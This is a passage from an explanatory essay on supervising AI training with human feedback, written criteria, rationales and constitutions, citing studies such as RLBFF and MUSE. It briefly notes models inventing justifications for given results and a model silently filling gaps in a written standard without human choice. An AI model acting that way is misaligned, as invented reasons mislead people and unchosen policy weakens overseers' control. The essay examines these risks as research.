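In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned human feedback into criteria of this kind. A language model extracted yes-or-no criteria, such as "accuracy of information", from annotators' written assessments of replies, and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a criterion only if all the annotators of a reply had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. This filter removes idiosyncratic complaints, but it would also remove a serious fault that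 only one careful annotator noticed.

They trained a reward model to judge whether a reply met a given criterion, and compared it with one trained only on preferences between replies to similar prompts. The scores on two tests of reward models were:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Criteria, always judged on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Criteria, chosen to suit the type of question | 83.6 | 76.3 |

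Much of the improvement on JudgeBench came from telling the model which criterion applied. When the criterion was always accuracy, the model's lead shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Stating the criterion therefore helped when the model was judging as well as in training, even though more than half of the distinct criteria were single words.

Baines and colleagues tested whether a written policy rule is enough without examples. They trained models on documents about all seven clauses of the charter, then on examples that required following only five of them. The models followed those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version not trained on the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

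Even these modest gains depended partly on the documents' examples of models following the two clauses. When the researchers replaced those examples with the same amount of general description, the gains shrank. A policy that states a rule without applying it to a case may leave out what a model most needs. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

### Learning from answers alone

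The main objection to worrying about gaps is that models may not need human-written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only the final answer, so nobody has to write "96 − 15 = 81" for the baker's problem. A model that skips this step and gets the wrong answer receives no reward. Rahman and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and it raised their model's average score from 34.5% to 43.9%.

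The method also resolves some of the ambiguity about rules. A model can reach 27 by bad reasoning, but the same reasoning will fail on most other problems, and the model gets no reward when it fails. For mathematics and programming, this is a good reason to expect gaps in human explanations to matter less than they used to.

However, it needs some success to start from. Mendes and colleagues tried it on DAIL's contest problems, none of which their model had solved. After training, the model solved fewer new problems than before when it had many attempts. Checkers can also be wrong. *RLBFF* gives the example of a program that rejects "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours".

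A more basic limit is that many tasks have no answer that a program can check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the example of an engaging story, whose quality depends on things like pace and plot. Whether a message reveals too much about a colleague depends on what people consider private. A program such as Isabelle can check a formal proof, but a person or another model has to judge a proof written in ordinary prose. When a program can't check the answer, somebody has to supply the standard, and the reward will have any gaps that the standard has.

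### Reasons behind scientific choices

Research decisions are an example of work that is hard to check, because a scientist's reasons for choosing one method over others may take years to prove right or wrong. *MUSE* (Cohen and Hope, 2026) collects 32,557 such decisions from scientific papers, each with a problem, a solution and the rationale connecting them. In one, the problem is to find documents that cover different aspects of a query. The solution is to represent each document using separate attention heads (components of a language model), and the rationale is that different heads capture different aspects.

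Cohen and Hope trained two 32-billion-parameter models to propose solutions, with and without a rationale first. GPT-5 then rated solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10:

| Model and measure | Before training | Trained on solutions | Trained on rationales and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-32B, feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |
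| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, novelty | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, feasibility | 6.34 | 6.34 | 6.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, technical detail | 3.01 | 2.98 | 2.96 |

For Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 preferred the rationale-trained version's solution on 63% of problems and the solution-only version's on 21%. For the DeepSeek model, rationales made no significant difference. Rationales undid much of the damage to Qwen from training on solutions alone, but neither model became better than it had been before training.

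Length may also explain part of the benefit. The solutions that improved most tended to be those that had become longer, and GPT-5 may have given longer answers higher marks. Cohen and Hope argue that the extra detail was warranted, but nobody tested whether the proposed solutions would work.

That problem affected the training as well. No program could check a research idea, so the reward came mostly from a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged whether each solution was correct. Reinforcement learning still needed a standard for judging solutions, but another model now applied it.

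### Who is supervising when a model completes the reason?

Scientists, like annotators, leave much of their reasoning unstated, and Cohen and Hope found rationales the hardest part to recover. GPT-4o wrote the rationales from the papers, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote them because they overlapped too much with the solutions. Claude Opus 5.5, which is from the same model family as the rewriter, then judged that 74.3% expressed the scientists' own justification. By that count, about a quarter of the supposedly human rationales did not. The paper gives the sample as 200, but the percentages fit a sample of 109.

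If a model expands a reviewer's reason, such as "because it gives medical advice", into a rule, the policy comes from the model, even if the reviewer chose the label. If Tan is right that people can label correctly without being able to explain why, the reviewer may have no clear rule to compare it with. A model can also invent a justification for a result it was given, a problem that DAIL is designed to correct for in solutions.

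People can keep control by writing the general standard and letting a model apply it. Kutasov and colleagues did this with a second dataset, in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas. Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of a constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. The model acted unethically in 19% of tests when trained without this rewriting and in about 1% when trained with it. This is strong evidence that a written standard can improve training data. But if the constitution has a gap, Claude fills that gap across thousands of responses without any person choosing how.

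Approving a completed reason is less work than writing one, and people may recognize a rule that they couldn't have put into words. The evidence that they do this reliably is limited. In *RLBFF*, three volunteers checked 126 criteria against the feedback the criteria came from, and a majority accepted 88.9% of them, but agreement among the volunteers was only moderate (0.447). They were also checking whether a criterion matched a text, which is easier than checking whether a rule matches someone's unwritten standard.

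A reviewer's approval of a rule is least informative when the reviewer sees only the original case. Rules A, B and C all seem right for "Double your dose tonight", so a reviewer could sincerely approve any of them. The replies about the blister and the chest pain would show how the rules differ. The reviewer could label those replies first, then check which rule matches the labels.

Tamber and colleagues took a similar precaution. Annotators had to submit their labels and reasons before they saw a model's comparison of the two messages, and could then revise their answers. The comparison listed what each message contained, without any judgement. This way, a model can help annotators catch oversights without suggesting a verdict in advance.

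Researchers could compare approving a rule with writing one by having some reviewers write their rule in full and others approve or correct a model's version. Each reviewer would then label new cases, and the better method would be the one whose rules predicted those labels more accurately. Some of the model's versions should contain deliberate mistakes, to show how often reviewers approve a rule they don't hold.
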